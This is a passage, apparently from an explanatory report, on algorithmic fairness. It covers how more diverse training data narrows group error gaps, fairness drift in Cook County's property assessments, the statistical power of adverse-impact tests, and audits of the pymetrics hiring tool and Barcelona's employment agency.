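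This reply is strongest when the institution itself bears the loss. A bank, however, may pass the cost on to other borrowers through higher interest rates. In pretrial release, Corbett-Davies and colleagues measure the loss in terms of public safety, so the people harmed include victims of crime. When a programme has a fixed number of places, as in Kansas, the loss falls on the people who lose theirs, unless the county adds more places.

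## What does more inclusive training data fix, and what does it leave?

Constraints and new thresholds mostly move a model's mistakes from one group to another. Better data can remove some mistakes, so a developer with too few records of one group may be able to help that group by collecting more, without harming anyone else. How well this works depends on why the model makes mistakes about the group.

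### Which errors shrink with more data

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into three parts. Variance is the error that comes from training on one particular sample. A lender with only 400 records of a group would get a noticeably different model from another 400. Bias, in the statistical sense used here, is the error that remains because the type of model cannot fit the group's pattern, as when a straight line has to follow a curve. Noise is whatever the recorded features cannot explain, such as why only one of two applicants with identical files repays. The gap between two groups' error rates is then

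gap = |(noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)|.

More records of the same kind reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and new features reduce noise. A fairness constraint reduces none of the three. If the groups differ in noise and the model is otherwise as good as possible, a constraint can equalise their error rates only by adding bias or variance.

Error usually falls as the sample grows, but at a slowing rate. For example, a group's error might be n^(−0.5) + floor, where n is the number of training records from the group and the floor combines its bias and noise.

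| Records from the group | Error with a floor of 0.10 | Error with a floor of 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 1,600 | 0.125 | 0.165 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Suppose a developer has 10,000 records from group A and 400 from group B, and both groups have an error floor of 0.10, the lowest error rate that more data can achieve. The model's error rate is 4 points higher for group B. Collecting another 1,200 records from group B cuts the gap to 1.5 points without raising group A's error rate, but closing the rest of the gap takes 8,400 more. If group B's floor is 0.14 instead, a gap of 4 points remains even when both groups have 10,000 records, and collecting equal numbers of further records from each group will never close it.

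A developer can estimate these curves by training on random subsets of increasing size and plotting each group's error. Chen and colleagues did this with census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training records cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. They estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 points in false negative rates and about 8 points in false positive rates. Such estimates are rough, because at realistic sample sizes variance obscures how much error would remain with unlimited data.

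The remaining gap was much larger among managers and executives than in other occupations. In that group, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. More detailed job categories might help there, which would mean adding a column to the data instead of more rows.

A group's size in the data poorly predicts a model's error for that group. In one test, a model used intensive-care notes to predict deaths. White patients made up 71% of the data and Hispanic patients 3.4%, yet the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients.

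### Dividing a data budget

A developer who can afford a fixed number of records has to decide how many to collect from each group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, extend the learning curve to allow for what a model learns about one group from the others:

error_g = σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g.

Here n_g is the number of records from group g, n is the total number of records, and δ_g is the group's floor. If σ_g is large, the model needs records from that group in particular, whereas records from any group help if τ_g is large.

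When p and q are the same for every group, average error across the population is lowest when each group's share of the training records is proportional to (γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is the group's share of the population. With p = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should get 19% of the records if σ² is equal across groups, and 37% if its σ² is four times everyone else's. An extra record reduces error more in a group that has few records, so even a developer who cares only about overall accuracy should over-represent a small group unless that group is unusually easy to learn.

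Rolf and colleagues varied each group's share of the training data in five datasets. Overall error barely changed across a wide range of splits, while each group's error could change a lot, so adjusting the split could often help one group with little increase in overall error. Overall error changed more at extreme splits. On photographs of skin lesions, overall performance worsened sharply once patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of the training images. The fitted curves suggest that adding images of younger patients did little to improve the model's performance on older ones, although adding images of older patients did improve its performance on younger ones.

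Giving existing records more weight helped less than a better-balanced dataset did. It helped most when a group was very small, but on book reviews it increased the error.

The curves can also guide the next round of collection. Rolf and colleagues took a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres, fitted the curves, and chose the split that should minimise the higher of the two errors. On average, this beat both an equal split and one that matched the population, without raising overall error. But a pilot this small is a rough guide at best, because the recommended share for one genre in a new batch of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82% across pilots.

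### When a group's share makes no difference

A model sometimes works equally well for a group that is missing from its training data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained models that already had some general training, using sets of equal size and raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. A model that detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays did as well on older patients when this further training included none of them as when it included only them. But a model that classified skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on that source.

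The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit. Some groups gained nothing from a larger share of the training data, even though they had been rare in the earlier training or the model had performed worst on them. Alloula and colleagues propose looking at the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts each image before making a prediction. If two groups' images occupy separate regions of that space, the model has to learn the task in each region. If the regions overlap, it can learn the task from either group. They proved a version of this for models in which only the last layer changes, and in their experiments the degree of separation correlated with the benefit.

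The evidence that separation causes the difference is preliminary. Still, measuring separation takes few resources compared with recruiting thousands of patients, and the measurements were used to help choose further training data for two large image-text models.

### When data from elsewhere does harm

The learning curve applies only if new records come from the same population as the old ones. A hospital that has used all its own records has to borrow from other hospitals, whose patients, equipment and record-keeping differ. A larger sample reduces variance, but if the borrowed records follow a different pattern, the model also learns things that are wrong for the hospital's own patients.

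*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) tested how adding training data from other hospitals affected predictions of death in intensive care at 12 American hospitals. Each model was scored by how often it ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. Adding one hospital's records raised this score by 8 points at a second hospital and lowered it by 1 point at a third.

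To choose among sources, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. The more easily it did so, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to perform at the other, although the correlation was modest (−0.30). Comparing the patients' age, sex and race did not reliably predict performance. At one hospital, adding data from the three most similar sources raised the score from 84.2% to 85.5%, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 82.6%.

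The same choice could make a model less fair. At that hospital, adding the three most similar sources widened the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 19.8 to 44.8 points, and accuracy for the worst-served group fell from 75% to 50%. At another hospital, the same rule cut the gap from 32.9 to 5 points. Shen and colleagues suspect that the results conflict because the groups were small, since each test set had only 400 patients.

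In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) looked for a rule for choosing additional data sources that would improve accuracy for a given group. They tried sources with the highest share of the group, those with the most records of it, and those whose records of it looked most similar. None of these criteria reliably predicted whether accuracy for the group would improve. At one hospital, every added source improved accuracy for white and Black patients and for patients overall, but nearly all of them reduced it for patients recorded as "other".

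Accuracy tracked how closely the model's predictions matched each group's death rate, partly as a matter of arithmetic. If a model predicts that 5% of a group will die and 12% do, it must be wrong about at least 7% of the group. Adding records from a hospital with a different death rate can create such a mismatch. Tan and colleagues got the best results by adding data and then recalibrating the scores with isotonic regression, which suggests that the two remedies complement each other.

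Developers with no other source of data sometimes copy the records they have or generate synthetic ones. Tan and colleagues note that copies contain no new information and encourage a model to memorise the few people in those records. Generative models can produce new examples and work better than copying for complex data such as images. But a generator whose training data includes 40 patients from a group cannot learn from them how a disease looks in the rest of that group. It fills the gaps with patterns from other people, which may be wrong wherever the groups differ.

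### Fairness that does not travel

A model that is fair at the hospital that supplied its training data can be unfair at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on other collections, including ones from Spain and Vietnam. Even in Boston, ordinary models had large gaps between groups of patients. For example, the rate of missed cases of enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several fairness methods closed such gaps with little loss of overall performance.

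Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but their fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic that the researchers examined, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The models that stayed fairest were often those whose internal representations encoded the least information about a patient's age, race or sex. A hospital that buys the model with the smallest fairness gap in the vendor's tests may therefore be choosing badly, and should test the model on its own patients.

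*The Case for Local AI Development* (2026) argues for going further by building systems from local data. Its example is screening former miners in southern Africa for tuberculosis and silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust. Systems trained on other populations lose accuracy when patients, diseases or imaging methods differ, often more for some groups than for others.

Very large training sets have not eliminated bias. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a leading model trained on images and text together. On five collections of chest X-rays, the model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps between groups were larger than those of radiologists. The study did not vary the make-up of the training data, so it cannot show how much a more diverse training set would have helped.

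### What representation costs the people represented

Collecting diverse data properly is expensive. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the making of FHIBE, a set of photographs that Sony's AI division published in 2025 for testing whether image models work equally well for different people. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas. Everyone photographed gave consent and reported their own ancestry and pronouns, and the median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage.

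The team spent nearly $308,500 collecting 28,703 images to obtain the final set. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost around another $450,000. The total was about $74 per published image, excluding the time of 25 staff. FHIBE is a test set, and training a large model takes far more images. At the average collection price of $10.75 per image, a million images would cost nearly $11 million, which helps to explain why developers take photographs from the web without asking.

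Consent also has to be ongoing. Xiang and colleagues let participants withdraw their images at any time and keep their payment, and promise to replace removed images as far as possible. Withdrawal is easier to honor for a test set than for training data, because deleting a photograph does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

Privacy limits what the set can reveal. The team painted over bystanders and number plates instead of blurring them, since a tattoo can identify someone whose face is blurred. It recorded some participants' disabilities and pregnancies but published only totals, so outsiders cannot use the set to test for bias on those characteristics. Even so, combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images. Bias is hardest to test for in the rarest groups, whose members may also be the easiest to identify.

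Being represented in training data can burden a group. Rolf and colleagues warn that collecting data from particular groups can subject them to undue surveillance or bypass their consent. After the Gender Shades audit exposed errors in their face-analysis products, companies reduced those errors by collecting more images. But people whom the police already watch closely may not welcome a system that recognises them more reliably.

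Detailed test data can sometimes make such collection unnecessary. Three face-verification models were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she", and Xiang and colleagues traced the difference to the greater variety of hairstyles in this group. A developer could make the models more robust to changes of hairstyle instead of gathering more images of women's faces. In another test, a model that detects people seemed to perform better for people with darker skin on FHIBE, although an older dataset had suggested the reverse. Among images showing most of the body, the difference between skin tones was no longer significant.

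FHIBE also exposed problems that better recognition would not solve. When asked what crime a person had committed, BLIP-2, an older image-text model, gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry. The proper response was to name no crime. FHIBE probably understates some errors, because its subjects tend to be centred and close to the camera, and models often did better on it than on photographs from the web.

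### Why data cannot correct a wrong target

All these methods help a model predict the outcome in its records more accurately. If that is the wrong outcome to predict, more data makes the model better at the wrong task. Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in 2019 with an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much patients would cost rather than how much care they needed. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

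Suppose two patients each need care worth $10,000, but one has trouble reaching a clinic and receives only $7,000 worth. A perfect model of cost predicts $10,000 for the first and $7,000 for the second. If the programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it rejects the second patient. A model trained on few records might have predicted $8,500 by mistake, and the programme would have accepted that patient. More data would correct the error, so the programme would exclude such patients more consistently.

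The learning curve does not show the problem, because it measures error against recorded costs. Chen, Johansson and Sontag do not analyze historical bias in the labels, and Rolf and colleagues caution that more thorough data collection is unlikely to fix a badly measured target. The remedy is to predict something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions. That measure is also imperfect, because people who rarely see a doctor will have fewer diagnoses on record.

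### Cook County's property assessments

Property assessment has a better target, because a home's sale price shows what a buyer would pay. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the assessor estimates the value of every home, and owners pay tax in proportion to that estimate. For years the office valued cheap homes at a higher share of their market price than expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid a higher effective tax rate. Price is not a protected attribute, but neighbourhoods with many Black and Hispanic residents tend to have cheaper homes.

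In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied what happened when the county changed its method. Until 2018, the office fitted simple linear models to each township and then adjusted values by hand, without keeping proper records. The new system uses gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and adds data such as flood risk, airport noise and distance to public transport. The county reassesses a third of its area each year, so the system reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

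For each sale, Liu took the logarithm of the ratio of assessed value to sale price, and measured how it changed with the logarithm of the price. A slope of zero means the office values cheap and expensive homes at the same share of their price. Chicago's slope in 2020 was −0.43, so if the office valued a $200,000 home at its full price, it would value a $543,000 home at 65% of its price.

Some of this slope is unavoidable. A home that happens to sell for an unusually low price will look over-assessed even if the assessor valued it correctly.

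The staggered timetable provided a comparison group:

effect = change in Chicago's slope − change in the slope of areas not yet reassessed.

The subtraction removes changes that affected the whole county equally. It assumes that, without the reform, Chicago's slope would have changed by the same amount as the suburbs', as it broadly had before 2021.

Using 176,567 sales, Liu found that the reform raised Chicago's slope by 0.216, which removed about half of the relative over-assessment of cheaper homes. The assessment of the $200,000 home fell by 19.4% relative to that of the $543,000 home. If this change came entirely from a lower assessment of the cheaper home, its owner would save about $660 a year. The average error in assessed values fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. The improvement lasted through the two years studied and remained after appeals, although owners of expensive homes appeal more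 often and win larger reductions.

The result for race is less certain. Among homes with the same price, those in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had lower assessments before the reform, because the old method pulled each home's assessment towards its neighbourhood's average. The reform also weakened this pattern, so by this measure it reduced those neighbourhoods' relative advantage.

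The old models had treated very different homes too much alike. This had done the most damage in the cheapest and most expensive thirds of districts, where errors fell by 32% and 39%, compared with 21% in the middle third. In Chen, Johansson and Sontag's terms, a more flexible model can reduce bias and detailed information about location can reduce noise, but adding more sales to the old models might not have reduced either.

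Liu cannot say how much the data contributed, because the county changed the model, the data and its procedures together. In 2021 the office also shifted whole bands of predicted values towards recent sale prices, which directly flattens the slope. The office dropped this step when it reassessed Chicago in 2024, but kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy and about 70% of the flattening. The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of sales suggests, because there are only three regions to compare. The p-value was 0.03 in the main analysis and 0.08 in a version that left out race.

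### Why the suburbs gained so little

The same system did almost nothing for the slope when it first reached the suburbs.

| Area and year | Average error before | Average error after | Effect on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | 40.0% | 28.0% | +0.22 |
| Northern suburbs, 2022 | 17.1% | 15.9% | +0.04, not significant |
| Southern suburbs, 2023 | 26.7% | 26.7% | +0.01, not significant |

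The northern suburbs had little error to remove. The result in the southern suburbs is more surprising, because their slope in 2017 was −0.46, about as bad as Chicago's. But a reassessment in 2020, before the new system arrived, had already cut their average error from 35.7% to 26.7%. The housing market explains much of the rest.

Assessed values stay fixed for three years while prices change. Suppose the office values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $400,000. If the cheaper home's price rises by 30% and the more expensive one's by 8%, both assessments end up at about 92% of the price. The relative over-assessment disappears without any action by the office. In the southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while those in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter. By 2022 these price changes had removed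 the part of the slope that came from differences between neighbourhoods.

Measured by repeat sales of the same homes, prices in the cheapest fifth grew by 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022, but by only 4% in 2023. The new system was trained on data from the boom years, so it set values too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest. In Chicago, prices in cheap neighbourhoods kept rising after the reassessment, so the system's values there turned out low, which helped the owners. Liu estimates that the two areas' different starting points explain about half of the difference in their slopes across neighbourhoods, and that the different errors in the new values explain the other half.

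The flexible model may even have been a disadvantage when the trend broke. Liu rebuilt simplified versions of the models from the county's archived data. The flexible one matched or slightly outperformed a simple regression until 2022, then did 0.7 points worse in 2023. These were not the models the county used, so this explanation is only plausible. The lack of progress was also not permanent everywhere, since the northern suburbs' slope improved by about 0.1 at their next reassessment in 2025.

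### Auditing a model in a moving market

A model's fairness can change after deployment, which researchers call fairness drift. While the southern suburbs' 2017 assessments were in force, the slope changed by nearly a fifth, although neither the model nor its values changed. An auditor who looked only at Chicago in 2021 would have called the new system a success, but one who looked only at the southern suburbs in 2023 would have found no benefit.

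Most audit rules require a check on a fixed schedule or when the developer changes the system. Liu suggests monitoring the market as well. The county could use sales records at any time to compare assessed values with prices in cheap and expensive areas, and order a full audit when values and prices begin to diverge. Nobody has tested whether this works better than a fixed schedule. It also depends on learning the correct value soon after the model estimates it, as the county does whenever a home sells. A lender can't learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid, so it would have to rely on indirect signs, such as a change in who applies.

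## What can an audit detect, and what data and access does it need?

In Cook County, anyone can compare a home's assessment with its later sale price. Most auditors have less to work with. They may not know the true outcomes, people's race or how the model works, and each of these gaps limits what they can detect.

### Who audits, and with what evidence

A company's own staff carry out an internal audit. In an external audit, someone who neither built nor operates the system assesses it against a stated standard. An external audit may be commissioned, where the company hires the auditor and agrees the scope in a contract, or independent, where the company has not hired the investigator, who may be, for example, a regulator, journalist or researcher. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses "external" only for commissioned audits and calls independent ones "third-party".

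Many audits examine recorded decisions. These show what happened to real people, but a gap between groups may have several causes, including differences in qualifications. To remove that ambiguity, an auditor can run a correspondence test, which compares decisions on cases that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the design to studies that answered real job adverts with made-up applications under distinctively white or Black names. In the largest such study, Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. The method works on human recruiters, conventional software and language models.

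Matched applications can also expose biased labels. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes work by Sariola and colleagues, who used data from a large test of age discrimination in hiring. Models that looked unbiased on the usual measures had a 10-point gap once the researchers corrected the labels in the test data.

But a correspondence test covers only the cases that the auditor invents. An employer might treat matched applications equally and still reject most real applicants from one group because of an unnecessary job requirement. The auditor must also be able to fake the input, which is easy with a CV but hard with a video interview. Random variation is another problem. In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported that recruitment software had given identical CVs different scores on different attempts. With such a system, the auditor must repeat the test many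 times to tell whether a difference between two matched CVs is due to chance.

### The test for adverse impact and its power

An auditor with recorded decisions usually starts with selection rates. Adverse impact requires an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. The usual significance test is the two-sample z-test:

z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)].

Here s_A and s_B are the two groups' selection rates, n_A and n_B are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. The denominator is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. The gap is significant if z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. For the made-up lender, z is 0.22 ÷ 0.022, or about 10.

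A test's power is the probability that it detects a real gap of a given size. Suppose an employer's true selection rates are 50% for group A and 40% for group B. For the z-test to detect this gap 80% of the time, the auditor needs the following number of people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385.

The 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the chance of detecting the gap from 50% to 80%. The gap is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

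| True selection rates | Impact ratio | People per group for 80% power | Chance of detection with 30 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 45% | 0.9 | 1,560 | 6% |
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | 385 | 12% |
| 50% and 30% | 0.6 | 90 | 37% |

With 30 people per group, an observed gap in selection rates is statistically significant only if it is very large, such as 15 people selected from one group and 7 from the other. Adding records from the larger group helps only up to a point. Even with unlimited records from that group, the auditor would need about 190 people from the smaller group to detect a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%.

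These figures are for the z-test alone. When the true impact ratio is exactly 0.8, the measured ratio falls below 0.8 about half the time, however many records the auditor has. With 385 people per group, the full two-part test would therefore find adverse impact about half the time.

Some groups are too small for any gap to be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated this limit for different rejection rates in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a model rejects 90% of applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the auditor can rule out chance. This matches the simple calculation that if everyone has a 90% chance of rejection, the chance that 35 people are all rejected is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%.

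The z-test therefore favours employers with few records. Cen and Alur compare its starting assumption, that no gap exists, to a legal presumption that the other side must disprove. An auditor could instead presume a gap of 10 points and ask the employer to disprove it. An employer that truly selects 50% of both groups would then need about 310 people per group to have an 80% chance of disproving the gap.

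### Many tests and repeated tests

An auditor who runs 1,000 tests at the 5% level should expect about 50 significant results even if no gaps exist. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction keeps false alarms to no more than about 5% of reported gaps, on average. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if chance were the only cause. The auditor ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and reports the k gaps with the smallest p-values.

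The correction also discards some real gaps. It suits an auditor who wants to know how many of a vendor's models have adverse impact. Someone who complains about one job, chosen before seeing any results, needs only one test.

Checking the same system repeatedly creates a similar problem. An auditor who tests the accumulated data ten times, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. Sequential tests allow continuous checking without this inflation. One version works like a series of bets:

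1. The auditor pairs each applicant from group A with one from group B, and ignores pairs in which the employer selected both or neither. If the groups have equal selection rates, each member of a remaining pair is equally likely to be the one selected.
2. Starting with an imaginary dollar, the auditor bets 20% of the current total on the group A applicant in each pair. The total rises by 20% after a win and falls by 20% after a loss.
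3. The auditor reports a gap if the total ever reaches 40 dollars. With fair bets, the chance of this is at most 1 in 40, the same risk that the z-test runs in one direction.

This takes about 375 pairs on average when the true rates are 50% and 40%, but only about 75 when they are 50% and 20%, so the auditor can stop a badly discriminating system early.

### The audit that pymetrics passed

The company pymetrics screened job applicants with computer games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from other players in its database. The model then recommended applicants who played like the staff.

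In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said that it debiased each of its algorithms by searching for the most predictive combination of game features that passed the four-fifths rule. It checked each candidate model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each racial group. If no model passed, it did not deploy one.

In 2020, pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit this process. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the auditors protected their independence. The company paid the university in full before seeing any findings, did not know which tests the auditors would run, and could not block publication. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but according to the paper, they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

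The auditors of pymetrics examined the code for seven completed models and the underlying data for one of them. They found that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly and did not use race or sex to make predictions. They also tried to get a biased model through the bias check by manipulating the data on current staff, and failed. A data scientist could in principle have skipped the check, but had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a colleague then reviewed. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the case as an example of accountability done well.

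The auditors and pymetrics had agreed not to examine whether the four-fifths rule was the right standard, whether the games predicted job performance, or how the models treated combinations of race and sex. The auditors also did not examine the yearly checks that pymetrics said it ran on real applicants. The full report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, omits its section on model training at the company's request, although the conference paper includes a less detailed version.

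### What pooling the jobs had hidden

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, later obtained the company's records of what happened to real applicants. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto the results.

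Across all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule, as the company's researchers had reported. But many positions failed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each one separately with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
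|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

Almost a third of Black applicants (30.70%) applied to at least one position with adverse impact against them. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. Without the correction for multiple testing, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136.

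Pooling hides such gaps because they can cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 500 Black and 500 white people apply for each kind of job:

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
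|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 (60%) | 250 (50%) | 1.2 |
| Finance | 150 (30%) | 250 (50%) | 0.6 |
| Both | 450 (45%) | 500 (50%) | 0.9 |

The pooled ratio is 0.9, but a Black applicant for a finance job has little more than half the chance of a white applicant. At pymetrics, pooling by occupation instead of across the whole company also hid most of the gaps. Bommasani and colleagues argue that US guidelines call for testing each job separately because they are meant to identify discrimination by a single employer, whereas official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to let a vendor merge data from many employers.

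The findings do not prove that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have performed in the jobs, and could not tell whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. They also did not know how each employer used the recommendations, although applicants the model did not recommend were probably unlikely to get an interview.

### Why the company's checks may have failed

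Neither study establishes why models that were supposed to pass the four-fifths rule failed it among applicants. The company tested its models on past players, and the most likely explanation, inferred from the two studies together, is that applicants for a particular job played differently. For example, Black applicants for an engineering job in London may differ from the Black players in a bias group drawn from many countries and occupations. A constraint that holds in one population can fail in another, as with the earlier example of the lender whose new applicants were mostly self-employed.

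Wilson and colleagues had warned that they could not directly check whether the bias group was representative. They regarded the company's yearly checks on real applicants as a reasonable safeguard, but the audit did not cover those checks. Some of the failing models may also have been built differently from those the auditors saw, because some employers had asked for changes to the standard process and the applicant data begin more than a year before the audit.

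Missing data on race makes the extent of the problem uncertain. Only 40.2% of applicants in the data had reported their race, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported it, so fewer than half of the 1,746 positions could be tested for adverse impact against Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted both the positions and the people affected. Small tests also have little power to detect adverse impact, which also suggests an undercount. But the impact ratio for a particular position could be too high or too low if the people who reported their race played differently from those who did not.

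In the same data, 4% of people who applied for ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. An audit of a single employer could not detect this problem, because doing so requires records that follow the same person from one employer to another.

### An employment agency in Barcelona

A model's recommendations are often only one step in a longer process. At Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, staff turn an employer's requirements into search terms, search for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the results. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022.

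Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not significant. But the shortlisting rates reveal gaps in particular kinds of work:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
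| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

There was no significant gap for jobs paying less than €15,000. By age, the gap was largest among people aged 46 to 55, where the agency shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men.

The overall parity is in hiring and these gaps are in shortlisting, so the two are not fully comparable. An auditor who pooled all shortlisting decisions would also have found a gap, of about 6.5 points in 2017 and 1.3 points in 2022. The agency did not systematically record what happened after it sent employers a shortlist, so the hiring figures may be incomplete.

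Selection rates do not include people who never entered the process. Galdón-Clavell therefore compared the candidates with official labour statistics. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but the candidate data contained none. The agency may have failed to register them, its search practices or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

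The audit could not identify the cause of the gaps. TalentClue did not tell the agency or the auditor how it matched and ranked candidates. Its search filters included sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters the staff used. Data on qualifications were unavailable, and 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender. The gaps could therefore have come from the platform, the staff or differences between candidates.

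Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, the firm that carried out the audit. The paper recommends continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluators, a service that firms like Eticas could sell. That is a reason for someone else to check the analysis, although the gap did narrow over five years, which supports repeated measurement.

### Searching for disadvantaged subgroups

Testing one attribute at a time can miss adverse impact on people who belong to several groups. When Bommasani and colleagues combined race and sex, they found that 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

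The number of possible subgroups grows quickly. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a subgroup's definition can require a "yes", require a "no" or ignore each attribute, which gives 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, combinations. With 20 attributes there are about 3.5 billion. Kearns and colleagues proposed an audit that looks for the worst violation among all of them. For demographic parity, it measures

violation = |gap in selection rates| × the subgroup's share of the population.

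The second factor prevents tiny groups with noisy rates from dominating the search, but it also makes a 30-point gap affecting 1% of people count for less than a 1-point gap affecting half of them. Ferrara and colleagues quote the objection that this may not adequately protect small subgroups, and they prefer a significance test suited to each group's size.

A computer cannot always avoid checking subgroups one by one. Finding a subgroup that a model rejects unusually often means finding a rule, based on people's attributes, that predicts the model's rejections better than guessing. A fast search that always found such a subgroup would therefore also solve a general learning problem known to be hard. Even for subgroups defined by simple lists of attributes, no method is fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

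Auditors can use an ordinary training algorithm to look for a rule that picks out a disadvantaged subgroup. This often works, but a failed search does not prove that every subgroup is treated equally. Any subgroup the search finds also needs to be confirmed, because a search through thousands of subgroups will find some that look disadvantaged only by chance. The auditor can search one half of the data and test the subgroup on the other half.

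### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

Many lenders and employers never ask about race. An auditor can estimate it from information such as surnames and addresses, but these estimates can make a gap between racial groups look larger or smaller than it is.

Suppose half of an employer's applicants live in a district that is 80% Black and 20% white, and the other half in a district that is 20% Black and 80% white. The auditor knows only where each person lives. The auditor can either assign everyone the most likely race for their district or count each person partly in both groups, so that someone from the first district counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. The table compares the estimates from both methods with the truth in two cases.

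| Cause of the gap | True rates, Black / white | Most likely race | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer selects 40% of people in the first district and 60% in the second, whatever their race | 44% / 56% | 40% / 60% | 44% / 56% |
| The employer selects 40% of Black people and 60% of white people in both districts | 40% / 60% | 44% / 56% | 46.4% / 53.6% |

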